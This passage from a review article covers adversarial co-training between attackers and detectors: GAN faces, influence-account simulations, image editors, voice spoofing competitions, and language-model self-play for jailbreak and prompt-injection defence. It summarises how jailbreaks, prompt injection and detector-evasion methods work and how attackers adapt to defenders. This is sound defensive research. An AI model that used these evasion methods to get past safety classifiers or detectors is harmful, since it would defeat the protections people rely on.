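| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise only | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
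| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

With JPEG compression or simple noise as the defence, the agent does worse than the 20% expected from random guessing, because the attack steers it towards a particular wrong product. The diffusion purifiers also lose much of their accuracy, but they remain far more accurate than the other two defences.

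Divide-and-Conquer is a purifier that adds more noise to the regions where the model's attention is highest. Accuracy under the non-adaptive attack was about the same without this refinement. SSNI, a purifier that estimates how much noise each input needs, did worse than a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on unaltered pages by the same amount. Its estimator rated the altered photographs as clean, so it added too little noise. Setting the noise level by inspecting the input also gives the attacker one more component to fool. In a smaller adaptive test on 20 pages, SSNI's accuracy fell from 45% to 30%.

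Lin and colleagues describe the adaptive results for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds, and their checks support this. On 20 pages, they ran the attack for three times as many steps and added a fresh start. Accuracy fell by another 15 points for the purifier with one fixed noise level, but by 2.5 points for the four-step version of Divide-and-Conquer. In a check on ten pages, accuracy under both purifiers barely changed between limits of 8 and 24 levels, then fell to about a third at 128. That is roughly what a working attack should produce, though ten pages are too few to reveal a subtle problem. They did not report either check for the version with more noise, whose 80.8% is the best adaptive result in the table.

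## Experiments that run the race for several rounds

An adaptive test usually ends after the attacker adapts to the detector. In practice, a defender who discovers the new fakes can retrain the detector on them, the attacker can adapt again, and the exchange can go on for years. Several experiments simulate this by having the two sides take turns, so researchers can check whether a detector keeps its gains from earlier rounds or only catches up with the latest attack.

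### Five rounds with synthetic faces

Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers*, ran five rounds with StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates realistic photographs of faces. In round 1 they trained a pool of generators in the usual way, each from a different random start and with its own discriminator. They then trained separate detectors to tell the pool's output from real photographs. A detector trained on only one generator often missed images from the others, so they trained each detector on 15 generators.

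Each later round began with a new pool of generators, trained from scratch. Besides its own discriminator D, each new generator G had to fool one detector from every earlier round. If C₁, …, Cₖ are those detectors, the generator minimised

L = −log D(G(z)) − φ · [log C₁(G(z)) + … + log Cₖ(G(z))]

where D and C give the probability that an image is real. The detectors stayed fixed while the generators trained. Even with φ at only 0.001, the generators learned to fool them early in training. Pathak and Dufour then trained new detectors on the new pool alone.

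The table gives the share of generated images that each round's detectors caught. All the images came from generators that the detectors had not trained on. The later generators were trained against other detectors from the same rounds, not the ones tested.

| Detectors from | Round 1 fakes | Round 2 fakes | Round 3 fakes | Round 4 fakes | Round 5 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 99.3% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
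| Round 2 | 0.0% | 99.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Round 3 | 0.1% | 73.4% | 95.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Round 4 | 0.4% | 86.8% | 18.4% | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Round 5 | 0.7% | 71.3% | 51.0% | 6.8% | 85.8% |

Each new set of detectors caught most of the current fakes, though the share fell from 99.3% to 85.8%. No detector caught more than 5.3% of the fakes from any later round. The generators evaded detection without losing image quality. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, stayed between 36.4 and 37.0 throughout.

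The later detectors also missed nearly all the fakes from round 1. Each detector was trained from scratch on only its own round's generators, so this was not a case of forgetting earlier training. But a defender who retrains only on the newest fakes would end up in the same position, and an attacker could then go back to an ordinary generator that anyone can download.

One remedy would be to run all five detectors and flag an image if any of them does. This would catch at least 86% of the fakes in every generation so far. But each detector wrongly flags up to 5% of real photographs, so the five together could flag as many as 25% if their mistakes didn't overlap. A sixth generation of fakes would probably get past all five, as each earlier generation got past the detectors that existed at the time.

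The defender has one advantage in these results, because the generators in a round moved to largely the same new artefacts even though they trained independently. A detector trained on 15 of them could recognise the rest only because they shared these artefacts. Pathak and Dufour take the lower figure in round 5 as a hint that the generators were beginning to develop different ones. If that continued, a defender would need samples from more and more generators to keep up.

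A much smaller GAN, trained on handwritten digits, learned to fool the particular detector it trained against but not other detectors from the same round. When Pathak and Dufour increased φ to try to correct this, its output collapsed. Evasion without loss of quality seems to require a generator with spare capacity. Current image generators have plenty, but this experiment did not include diffusion models.

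The full experiment took roughly 1,000 processor-weeks. Each of the five rounds used 15 generators for training and 10 for testing, and one StyleGAN2 generator took about a week on eight graphics processors. An attacker can get the same effect with far less computing. When Pathak and Dufour trained a finished round-1 generator a little further against a round-1 detector, its artefacts quickly changed to those of round 2.

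### Cycling between two sets of artefacts

In a second version of the experiment, new generators had to fool only the previous round's detector. They did this easily, but the detector from two rounds before detected their output. The generators were alternating between two sets of artefacts.

Suppose, for example, that a generator leaves either artefact X or artefact Y in its output, and a detector can look for only one of them. If the detector looks for X, the generator switches to Y. The detector then switches to Y, and the generator goes back to X. Each side wins only until the other switches, so neither gets better off with more rounds.

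In both versions of the experiment, testing only the latest detector against the latest generator would show that the new detector works well. To tell cycling from progress, researchers have to test each detector against the generators from every round, a method they call cross-play.

The cycle breaks if the generator must fool every earlier detector, because it can't return to X and has to switch to a third artefact, Z. StyleGAN2 switched to a new artefact in each of five rounds. Pathak and Dufour did not test the opposite case, in which the detectors train on the fakes from all earlier rounds.

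### Detectors of a different design

All the detectors in the five-round table were ResNet-50 networks. Pathak and Dufour also tried Inception-v3, which is about as large, and MobileNetV2, which has about a tenth as many parameters. They trained round-2 generators against a detector of each design and tested those generators on detectors they had not been trained against. The figures are again shares of fakes caught.

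| Detector in the test | Generator trained against ResNet-50 | Against Inception-v3 | Against MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

A generator that fools one ResNet-50 detector fools practically all other ResNet-50 detectors, but Inception-v3 detectors still catch about half of its images. Detectors of different designs evidently learn different artefacts, so using an unusual design gives some protection, as it seems to have done for the other teams in the image competition that Kim and colleagues entered. The protection is unreliable because the catch rate varied widely between pairs of generator and detector.

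The results for MobileNetV2 were odd. Six of the ten detectors with this design formed a group in which a generator trained against any one of them also fooled the other five most of the time. Yet the same six caught at least 98% of the images from generators trained against either of two other copies. Pathak and Dufour suggest that a small network learns only some of the available artefacts, and that different copies learn different ones. An attacker can't know which kind of copy the defender has, but this only adds to the attacker's work, because generators trained against several MobileNetV2 detectors at once also fooled copies they hadn't trained against.

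### Simulated influence accounts

A covert influence operation runs social media accounts that pose as ordinary users. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) simulated such accounts and trained detectors against them. They used 20 campaigns from Twitter's archive of state-backed operations, 12 for training and 8 for testing.

For each post, a simulated account chooses an emotion, whether to write something new or retweet, and how long to wait. A language model then writes the text. The detector reads the posts one at a time and after each one waits, flags the account or passes it as genuine. It gains one point for a correct decision, and loses one for a false alarm and two for a missed fake. Waiting carries a small penalty. The attacker sees the detector's decisions but not its confidence in them.

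Each attacker started as a copy of the archived accounts, a copy tuned to attract reactions, or a copy trained to evade a fixed detector. During the game it was trained to evade detection, attract reactions, or both. The three starting points and three goals make nine games, and in a tenth the attacker never adapts. Both sides received the same number of alternating training updates. Some updates used a stored earlier version of the opponent, or its stored posts, to keep each side from forgetting old strategies.

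Tian and Rizoiu then tested the attackers from all ten games against the detectors from all ten and ranked the attackers by how often the detectors missed them. They trained a new detector on all the attackers, starting with the easiest and adding harder ones, a sequence called a curriculum.

In the last test, Tian and Rizoiu froze four detectors and trained fresh attackers against each for 100 updates. GANBA's hardened voice detector was not tested this way. The table shows the spoof acceptance rate for the original attacker, then for the fresh one.

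| Frozen detector | Attacker copied from archives | Attacker tuned for reactions | Attacker trained to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on archived campaigns only | 41% → 78% | 28% → 52% | 46% → 81% |
| Co-evolved with evasion-trained attackers | 33% → 64% | 24% → 41% | 19% → 31% |
| Mixed population in random order | 22% → 37% | 17% → 26% | 21% → 34% |
| Ordered curriculum | 15% → 23% | 12% → 18% | 16% → 22% |

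The detector in the second row had specialised, so it worked well against fresh attackers of the kind it had trained with but accepted 64% of those that started as plain copies of archived accounts. Fresh attackers' highest success rates were 81% against the detector with static training, 64% against the specialised detector, 37% against the one trained with the mixed population and 23% against the one trained with the curriculum.

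This is good evidence that the advantage survives some adaptation, but a determined attacker would probably evade detection more than 23% of the time. The fresh attackers improved by 6 to 8 percentage points against the curriculum detector in 100 updates, and nobody ran them for longer. They were also penalized for straying from archived behaviour. In the original games, attackers of this type evaded detection 5 to 8 percentage points more often without the penalty. Every fresh attacker had one of the three familiar starting points and the same choices of emotion, post type and timing. A real operator could also coordinate accounts or buy old ones with a genuine history.

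The false-alarm rate is a problem too. In the main test against adaptive attackers, the curriculum detector accepted 15% of the fakes and flagged 10% of genuine accounts. If one account in a thousand belonged to a campaign, the detector would catch 85 of the 100 fakes among 100,000 accounts and wrongly flag about 10,000 people. The false-alarm rate might be lower for ordinary users, because the genuine accounts in the test resembled the campaigns in topic and activity.

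The curriculum detector had an F1 score of 0.81 on archived campaigns from states missing from the training data. (F1 combines missed fakes and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) With static training, the detector scored 0.62 on the same campaigns. IOHunter, an earlier detector that also uses connections between accounts, scored 0.79, and the difference between that and 0.81 is smaller than the variation between training runs. The training games clearly improved this particular detector, but better input data may help about as much.

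The experiment also shows a trade-off between evading detection and attracting reactions, but not one severe enough to protect the defender. Attackers that only sought reactions mostly became easier to catch, because they learned the rapid, emotional retweeting typical of the archived campaigns. The most evasive attackers waited longer and retweeted less, like ordinary users. But an attacker that had learned to attract reactions before the game could then learn to evade detection and still draw about 19 more predicted reactions per post than the attacker that never adapted.

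### Adaptation or just more training

A detector might improve from round to round only because it trains for longer or sees more data. In *SPARED*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with an image editor as the attacker and a vision-language model as the detector. The editor receives a real photograph and an instruction, such as to change an object, and tries to produce an edit that the detector misjudges. The detector then trains on each edited photograph alongside the original. Since the two have the same subject and resolution, it can't learn to tell them apart by features unrelated to the editing.

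All the versions in the table started from the same detector, which had completed one round against an editor that had not yet adapted. The figures are accuracies on two outside collections of images.

| Further training | DeepfakeJudge-Detect | AnomReason-Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 85.7% |
| Longer on the same fakes | 74.3% | 88.0% |
| New fakes from the unadapted editor | 73.7% | 86.8% |
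| One round with an adapted editor | 76.0% | 87.6% |
| Two rounds with adapted editors | 79.5% | 92.2% |

On the first collection, the two adversarial rounds added 7.4 points, while longer training on the old fakes added 2.2. Training on new photographs edited by the unadapted editor helped even less, despite a larger training budget than the entire adversarial schedule. On the second collection, longer training was slightly better than one adversarial round, and the adaptive method did better only after the second round. An adapting attacker therefore seems to provide a benefit that more data and more training do not.

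The attacker has to make the edits it is asked to make, though. The editor earned a reward only if a separate model confirmed that it had followed the instruction. When Bao and colleagues removed this condition for one round, the editor fooled the detector slightly more often while making smaller changes. The detector then trained on barely altered photographs labelled as fake, and its accuracy on the first collection fell to 66.7%. It flagged 62% of the real photographs as fake.

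Even the final detector flagged 30% of the real photographs in that collection and accepted 11% of the fakes. In the last round, mean accuracy across ten types of generator absent from training rose from 90.2% to 92.8%, but accuracy on images from one of them, Janus, fell from 86.5% to 73.1%. Bao and colleagues attribute the drop to a reward that doesn't account for how difficult each type of image is. Another possible cause is that each round's training set contained only the newest editor's fakes.

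The detector trains last, so no editor trained against its final version. These results therefore show how well the detector generalises to other people's fakes, but not how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

### Language models that attack and defend

Researchers have run the longest series of such games with language models. The attacks are mostly jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so the model answers it. Unlike the spoofs in the other experiments, jailbreaks require the defender to respond well and not just classify the input, but the training problem is very similar.

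In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious. The defender answers the rewritten request, and another model judges the result. The training includes harmless requests because a defender that faced only attacks could win by refusing everything.

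Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches an equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt in a way the judging model classifies as safe. Their training didn't reach that equilibrium. One model they trained through self-play, starting from Qwen2.5-14B, still gave harmful answers to 37% of the prompts in a difficult public collection, compared with 74% for the original model and 51% for a version trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks. Across the attack collections they tried, self-play usually, but not always, worked better than defender-only training.

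They also tested the model against three automated attack methods that weren't part of the self-play game. The success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a prompt, fell from 22% to 11%. AutoDAN, which searches for effective wordings, fell from 17% to 11%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a whole conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. This test compares self-play with the original model, not with defender-only training, so it can't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent that adapts.

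A successor, *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, November 2026), uses separate models for the attacker and defender. It addresses two failures of earlier games. One is strategy collapse, in which the attacker keeps using a few successful tricks and the defender learns to stop only those. The other is adversarial forgetting, which Yu and colleagues measure by replaying attacks that worked against an earlier version of the defender and calculating how much their average success rate has risen.

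To prevent collapse, DACE sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of disguise and gives the attacker a bonus for using neglected cells. To prevent forgetting, it stores successful attacks and mixes them into the defender's later training. The next table gives the success rates of outside attacks against versions of Qwen2.5-7B. MAGIC is an earlier system with a separate attacker and defender.

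| Outside attack | Original model | Self-play (Liu and colleagues) | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% | 17.8% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% | 22.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| X-Teaming | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 79.1% |

The gains extend beyond the game, and each system improves on the one before. They are smallest against X-Teaming, the only one of these attacks that unfolds over a conversation. DACE's attacker was never trained on attacks of that kind. Inside the game, DACE's attacker succeeded against the defender of the same round only 1.6% to 3.4% of the time. A developer who looked only at that figure would badly overestimate the model's safety.

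It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from greater variety. Near the end of training, DACE's attacker used 88% of the cells in the grid, compared with 46% for MAGIC's. But the entropy, which also reflects how evenly an attacker uses the cells, was almost the same for both, equivalent to about 32 equally common cells for DACE and 29 for MAGIC. DACE also stores old attacks, so comparing it with MAGIC can't separate the effects of the two changes.

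Later rounds bring smaller gains. *CHASE* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender for three cycles and scored the harmfulness of the defender's answers to five held-out types of attack. The mean score fell from 0.272 after the first cycle to 0.162 after the second and 0.115 after the third. The attacker got past the defender more often as training went on, but with rewritten requests that were less convincing and drew answers that were less harmful.

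### Why a population of opponents helps

The guessing game with artefacts X and Y also shows why old opponents are useful. A detector that trains only on the latest fakes learns to look for Y and may lose the ability to recognise X. If its training set still contains fakes with X, ignoring X increases its error in every round. If the network has the capacity for both, it learns both, and the generator gains nothing by going back to X.

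Storing everything and sampling at random, as Tian and Rizoiu do within each game, is the simplest method. It spends much of the training on attacks that no longer work. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) instead returns to past exchanges in which the model did badly. DACE estimates how dangerous each stored attack still is. If an attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, the estimate is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

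A new entry has one success and no failures, which gives an estimated success rate of 0.67. One refusal lowers this to about 0.5, and the attack stays in the pool in case the refusal was luck. After a second refusal the estimate is about 0.4, below the limit of 0.45, and the system deletes the attack. Both counts shrink by 10% each round, because a result against an old version of the defender is weaker evidence about the current one. To choose attacks to replay, DACE draws a random value from each attack's range of plausible success rates, so it sometimes retries attacks it has little evidence about.

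A population also prevents the specialisation seen in the influence-account experiment. A detector with one opponent can do well by exploiting that opponent's habits, but a detector with ten does better to learn what their fakes have in common, or at least to learn all ten sets of habits. The curriculum gives the detector more practice against the attackers it misses most, by making the probability of practising against each one proportional to exp(λ · miss rate). If λ were 5 and there were two attackers, one missed half the time and the other a tenth of the time, the first would get 88% of the practice and the second 12%.

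The order in which a detector faces its opponents also matters. Against evasion-trained attackers, Tian and Rizoiu's detector reached an F1 score of 0.78 when it faced easy opponents first, 0.70 in random order and 0.63 when it faced hard ones first. A detector that loses to every opponent at the start gets little useful feedback, much like a GAN's generator early in training.

The attacker needs a variety of opponents too. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. Training the defender alongside the attacker doesn't always keep the attacks varied, though, and a defender that beats a narrow attacker may still be vulnerable to other attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that joint training with a common reinforcement-learning method tended to make the attacks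 less diverse. MAGIC's attacker became so narrow that late in training it succeeded against unfamiliar models only 14% of the time, less than half as often as before training.

OpenAI ran into the same problem on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that practises prompt injection, which plants instructions in material such as a web page or an email so that an AI agent treats them as legitimate. In early runs against a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks. Against many defenders with different weaknesses, it learned to probe each one and adapt. In cross-play, later versions of the attacker also did better against nearly all earlier and later defenders, as expected if the attacker was making progress and not cycling.

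Wallace and colleagues then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests where the strongest attacks or whole types of task had been left out of its training. When GPT-Red attacked it in an unfamiliar set of scenarios and could revise each attack after seeing the response, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. That is a much harder test than replaying old attacks. But GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and Wallace and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, whereas Tian and Rizoiu did train new attackers against their frozen detectors.

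### Who sets the pace

In all these experiments, the same people control both sides, deciding what the attacker may change, how much training each side gets and when the game stops. Tian and Rizoiu deliberately gave attacker and detector equal numbers of updates within each game, which makes the comparison of training methods fair. Real attackers and defenders don't agree on such limits, and an operator with a large budget can keep training long after a researcher would have stopped.

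The defender in these experiments also gets a large, correctly labelled sample of each new generation of fakes as soon as it exists. Pathak and Dufour's detectors, for example, could learn from the output of 15 new generators. A real defender must first notice that something is getting through, then collect enough examples and be sure that they are fake. The state campaigns in Twitter's archive became available as training data only after the company had found them and removed the accounts.

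This delay can matter more than the quality of the detector. In the experiment with faces, a new detector caught about 95% of the current fakes, but only about 2% once the next generators had adapted to it. Suppose that attackers need one month to adapt to a new detector and the defender needs three months to collect the new fakes and retrain. The detector then works for one month in every four and catches about 25% of the fakes on average. If the defender needed one month and the attackers three, the average would be about 72%, with the same models on both sides.

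The calculation assumes that all attackers switch at once, although many would not bother to switch. It still suggests that a defender may gain more from finding new fakes sooner, or from limiting the queries that attackers use to adapt, than from another round of training against simulated opponents.

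## Competitions between generator teams and detector teams

In the multi-round experiments, the same researchers built both the generators and the detectors. A competition brings in independent teams who want to win and may try methods the organisers would not have thought of. The organisers also hold back the test data, or at least the correct answers, so that entrants can't fit their detectors to the test.

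The order of moves in a competition usually favours the detectors. Organisers collect the fakes first and then ask detector teams to find them. Outside competitions the order is often reversed, because a deployed detector stays in place while attackers work on it. Error rates from a competition are therefore a much better guide to performance in deployment if some attacker had a chance to respond to the final detectors.

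### NIST's text pilot

NIST's GenAI programme lets teams enter as generators, as detectors (which NIST calls discriminators) or as both. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes its first test, which began in April 2024. Generator teams received a set of topics, each with about 25 news articles, and their systems had to write a summary of at most 250 words for each topic. Detector teams received these summaries mixed with human-written ones, but not the articles. They scored each summary from 0 (human) to 1 (machine).

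NIST received 172 registrations, but only six generator teams and eleven detector teams took part. Four teams entered both generators and detectors, and NIST left out the results of each team's detectors against its own generators.

The next table shows the three detector rounds. The win rates come from a workshop presentation, Lee and Iyer (2025), *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*.

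| Detector round | New machine summaries from | Machine and human summaries in the test | Outside detector teams | Detector submissions | Detector win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NIST, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 64 and 40 | 11 | 50 | 52% |
| 2 | Six generator teams and NIST | 430 and 100 | 8 | 137 | 56% |
| 3 | Three generator teams and NIST | 1,503 and 180 | 6 | 161 | 76% |

NIST compared every detector submission with every generator submission. The detector won if its AUROC was above 0.5 and its mean squared error on the machine summaries was below 0.25. This is an odd definition of winning, because a detector that gave every machine summary 0.80 and every human one 0.79 would win, even though a threshold of 0.5 would label every human summary as machine-written. A detector could also lose despite separating the two groups perfectly at a threshold of 0.25, if it gave every machine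 summary 0.4 and every human one 0.1.

The rise from 52% to 76% also has several possible causes besides better detectors. Five of the eleven detector teams had left by the third round, and one company made 92 of that round's 161 submissions. Lee and Iyer found that some submissions were not serious attempts, including one that gave every summary a score of 1. Such entries can never win, so the win rate depends partly on how many each round contained.

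The third test set also reused all 530 summaries from the second, and these made up almost a third of the new set. Teams didn't receive the correct answers, but they saw their scores after each submission and could try again. A team that submits dozens of times can learn a good deal about a test set this way.

One company's results are better evidence of progress because it entered only one detector per round. Its AUROC against NIST's GPT-4 summaries rose from 0.938 in the first round to 0.997 in the third, when the test covered 45 topics instead of 10. Its third-round detector also had an AUROC of at least 0.996 against 25 submissions from the generator teams, and it gave human summaries very low scores. Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors generally improved, though they note that the rounds used different test sets.

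NIST hasn't published a count of the generators that fooled most detectors. Iyer and colleagues say only that there were some, and Lee and Iyer write that detectors did well except against "a handful of generator submissions". A stricter list for the third round contains the 27 pairings, out of nearly 8,000, in which the detector had an AUROC of 0.5 or less and rated the machine summaries as almost certainly human. These pairings involve only 10 detector submissions but 17 generator submissions, which came from all six teams and from NIST's own use of GPT-4. Most kinds of generator could therefore completely fool at least one detector.

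A detector could also do very well against one generator submission and fail against another from the same team. One company's detector in the third round gave almost every summary a score very close to 0 or 1, so its errors can be worked out from its published scores. It wrongly flagged one of the 180 human summaries. It caught every summary in seven submissions from one generator team, for an AUROC of 0.997, but none in two other submissions from that team or in two from other teams, for an AUROC of 0.497. The four submissions it missed came from the generators' first round, and the seven it caught came from their second. Pathak and Dufour's face detectors that were trained on the newest fakes also missed the older ones.

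The generator teams had some chance to adapt. Before the detector teams saw their summaries, a leaderboard showed how well NIST's baseline detector recognised them, and NIST's baselines included RADAR. After the second detector round, the generator teams could also see how their summaries had done against the other teams. But only three of the six teams submitted again, and a single company supplied at least 17 of the 21 new submissions. NIST ended the pilot after the third detector round, so no generator team could respond to the detectors that won 76% of the time.

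In October 2026, NIST listed a new text challenge and an image-watermark challenge as under way, and image and audio challenges as upcoming. It listed results only for the 2024 pilot. It had posted the plan for the new text challenge in September 2025 and scheduled a dry run for September and October 2026, but the two main phases had no dates.

NIST's *GenAI* plan for this challenge splits the attacker's work into two roles. Generator teams submit whole models, and "prompter" teams write instructions that make those models produce either accurate or deliberately misleading texts. This split is closer to a real influence campaign, whose operators usually write prompts for someone else's model. Detectors must estimate whether a machine wrote a text and what share of the public would believe it. A second phase could let prompters respond to the detectors from the first, but within each phase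 the detectors would presumably still judge existing texts.

### Voices tuned against surrogate detectors

The 2024 speech competition ASVspoof 5 collected its attacks from outside contributors but ranked only the detectors. In the first of its two tracks, a detector had to separate genuine speech from spoofs, as a social media site might. In the second, a complete system compared each recording with a known sample of the claimed speaker's voice, as a bank would. The system had to accept genuine speech from that speaker and reject both impostors and spoofs.

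ASVspoof 5 took its genuine speech from almost 2,000 people who recorded themselves on their own equipment, whereas earlier editions used about 100 speakers recorded in a studio. The final test for the first track contained 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 spoofs made in 16 ways. Some recordings had also gone through telephone simulation or compression.

Wang and colleagues divided the speech collection into three parts so that the contributors could practise before the final test. The first group built speech generators on the first part, and the organisers used their output to train surrogate detectors. A second group cloned voices from the second part, tested the clones against the surrogates, and tuned their systems. They then used the tuned systems to clone the voices in the third part for the final test. Seven of the 16 attacks also used the Malafide filter, the Malacopula filter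 or both.

Teams could enter a closed condition, which allowed only the competition's training data, or an open one, which also allowed outside data and models pre-trained on other speech. The table shows results for the first track. The last two columns give the competition's weighted cost, first at the best possible threshold and then at one fixed in advance. A detector that accepted every recording would score 1.

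| Detector | Condition | Equal error rate | Cost, best threshold | Cost, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 (organisers' baseline) | Closed | 36.0% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| AASIST (organisers' baseline) | Closed | 29.1% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| First place | Closed | 8.6% | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Third place | Closed | 10.4% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| First place | Open | 2.6% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Third place | Open | 3.4% | 0.09 | 0.14 |

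When Panariello and colleagues tested AASIST on unfiltered spoofs from the 2019 competition, its equal error rate was 0.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that noisier recordings and stronger attacks explain why the baselines did so badly this time. But the attackers had also practised against surrogates that included AASIST and RawNet2, trained on speech and spoofs from the same sources as the competition's training data. These were near copies of the baselines, whereas the attackers had never seen the entrants' detectors. Some of the gap between 29.1% and 8.6% may reflect this difference in exposure rather than better detection.

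The same caution applies to the even better results in the open condition. The leading detectors there used large self-supervised speech models, but none of the surrogates did, and nobody in ASVspoof 5 tuned an attack on the winning detectors. In Panariello and colleagues' experiment, a detector of this type did much worse against a filter tuned on it than against filters tuned on other detectors.

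In the second track, combining speaker verification with the AASIST baseline lowered the cost only from 0.69 to 0.68. The best entries lowered it to 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.08 in the open one. The best teams used 3 to 12 spoofing detectors but only one or two speaker-verification systems, which suggests they expected the most benefit from spoofing detection.

### The filters and the other attacks

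In 2026, Wang and colleagues published an analysis of results from 53 teams, comparing fakes with and without the filters. In the closed condition of the first track, Malafide made one synthetic voice substantially harder to detect. Malacopula, the filter aimed at speaker verification, had a smaller effect there, but in the second track it raised the median cost for the better half of the entries by more than 0.1. The detector that won the first track's closed condition did better on two of the Malacopula attacks than on the fakes they were based on, much as AASIST had in the earlier Malacopula tests.

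Detectors that used pre-trained speech models were much better at catching filtered fakes, though these remained somewhat harder to catch than ordinary ones. The most difficult attack in the open condition was YourTTS, a voice cloner that anyone can download. Its median detection cost was 0.33 for the better half of the entries. The contributors apparently used it without tuning it on the surrogates, so an attacker might gain more by trying several public voice cloners than by spending weeks tuning one.

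Newer attacks were not always harder to detect. In the closed condition, the hardest was MaryTTS, an old system that joins pieces of recorded speech, while two recent voice cloners were among the easiest. In the open condition, MaryTTS became one of the easiest. A detector that has learned the traces of neural networks may find none in speech assembled from real recordings.

Neural compression also made detection harder. On speech compressed with Encodec, the neural compressor in the test, the best closed detector had a cost of 0.35 and the second best 0.55. Neural compression affects genuine speech too, because the network reconstructs the whole recording and may leave traces of synthesis in a real person's voice. As more phone and messaging apps adopt it, some of the clues that detectors now use could become common in ordinary calls.

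### Good rankings with unusable thresholds

The detector that won the open condition would have accepted every spoof at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance. They had set it at −log 1.9, or about −0.64, assuming that each score was a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if it is genuine than if it is spoofed. The winning detector instead gave scores between 0 and 1, all of which are above that threshold.

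Fourteen of the 34 entries in the open condition had the same cost as accepting everything. The organisers had encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios but didn't require them, and the official ranking didn't depend on whether teams did so. The fix is often simple. Wang and colleagues converted the winner's scores with the formula log(y/(1 − y)), where y is the original score, and the resulting decisions were far better. The conversion is equivalent to moving the threshold on the original scale to 1/2.9, or about 0.34.

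The cost at the fixed threshold is closer to what a user would experience. A user who wanted a detector that needed no further adjustment would have done better to buy the third-placed one in the open condition, whose team had calibrated its scores.

The organisers protected their test data better than NIST did. Teams could make up to four submissions a day in the trial phase, scored on a subset of the test recordings, but only one in the final phase, scored on the full set. However, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that the attack methods were partly undisclosed, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

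ASVspoof 5 also let the detector teams go last, because contributors finished their attacks before entrants submitted their final detectors. Its attackers were still more adaptive than those in most earlier editions, where organisers had checked only that the spoofs fooled a speaker-verification system.

### BitMind's continuous competition

A competition with no final round could let both sides keep responding to each other. BitMind, a company that sells deepfake detection, runs one on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe the system and evaluate the detector BitMind builds from it. Both work for BitMind, so this is the company's own account. The testing software is public, but the detector's weights are not.

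Some participants run image and video generators. Others check that each output matches the requested prompt and carries valid information about its origin. Participants who run generators earn an additional, delayed reward based on how often their output fools the current detectors. The organisers refresh the test material about every four hours, so new generators can enter the tests quickly.

Detector entrants submit trained models, and the best one in each round takes the whole reward for its type of media. Its score is

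s = M^0.4 · B^0.6

where M measures how well its decisions match the truth and B how accurate its probabilities are, both scaled so that higher is better. A detector with M = 0.9 but B = 0.5 scores 0.63, while one with 0.8 on both scores 0.8. Under this rule, a detector with an excellent ranking and meaningless probabilities, like several in ASVspoof 5, would probably lose. The winner-take-all payment has a disadvantage, though. A specialist that catches one rare kind of fake earns nothing unless it is also the best overall.

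BitMind then retrains and extends the winning design to make its commercial detector. To see whether this process keeps the detector current, Miyachi and Uys tested three versions from different dates on a fixed set of genuine media and fakes from recent generators, including the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The figures are AUROCs.

| Version | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
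| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| 15 April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The November version's training data included no fakes from the test generators. The later versions were trained on fakes from the same generator families, though not on the test items themselves. The November figures therefore show how well the detector detects fakes from unfamiliar generators, while the later improvement shows how much it gains from training on those families.

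The study doesn't show that the competition was necessary either. The later versions may also have had better architectures, and Miyachi and Uys did not retrain one architecture with and without the newest data. BitMind might have achieved much of the gain by downloading each new generator and retraining its own detector every few months. The SPARED experiment was better designed in this respect because it tested such alternatives.

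### Low false-alarm rates and later attacks

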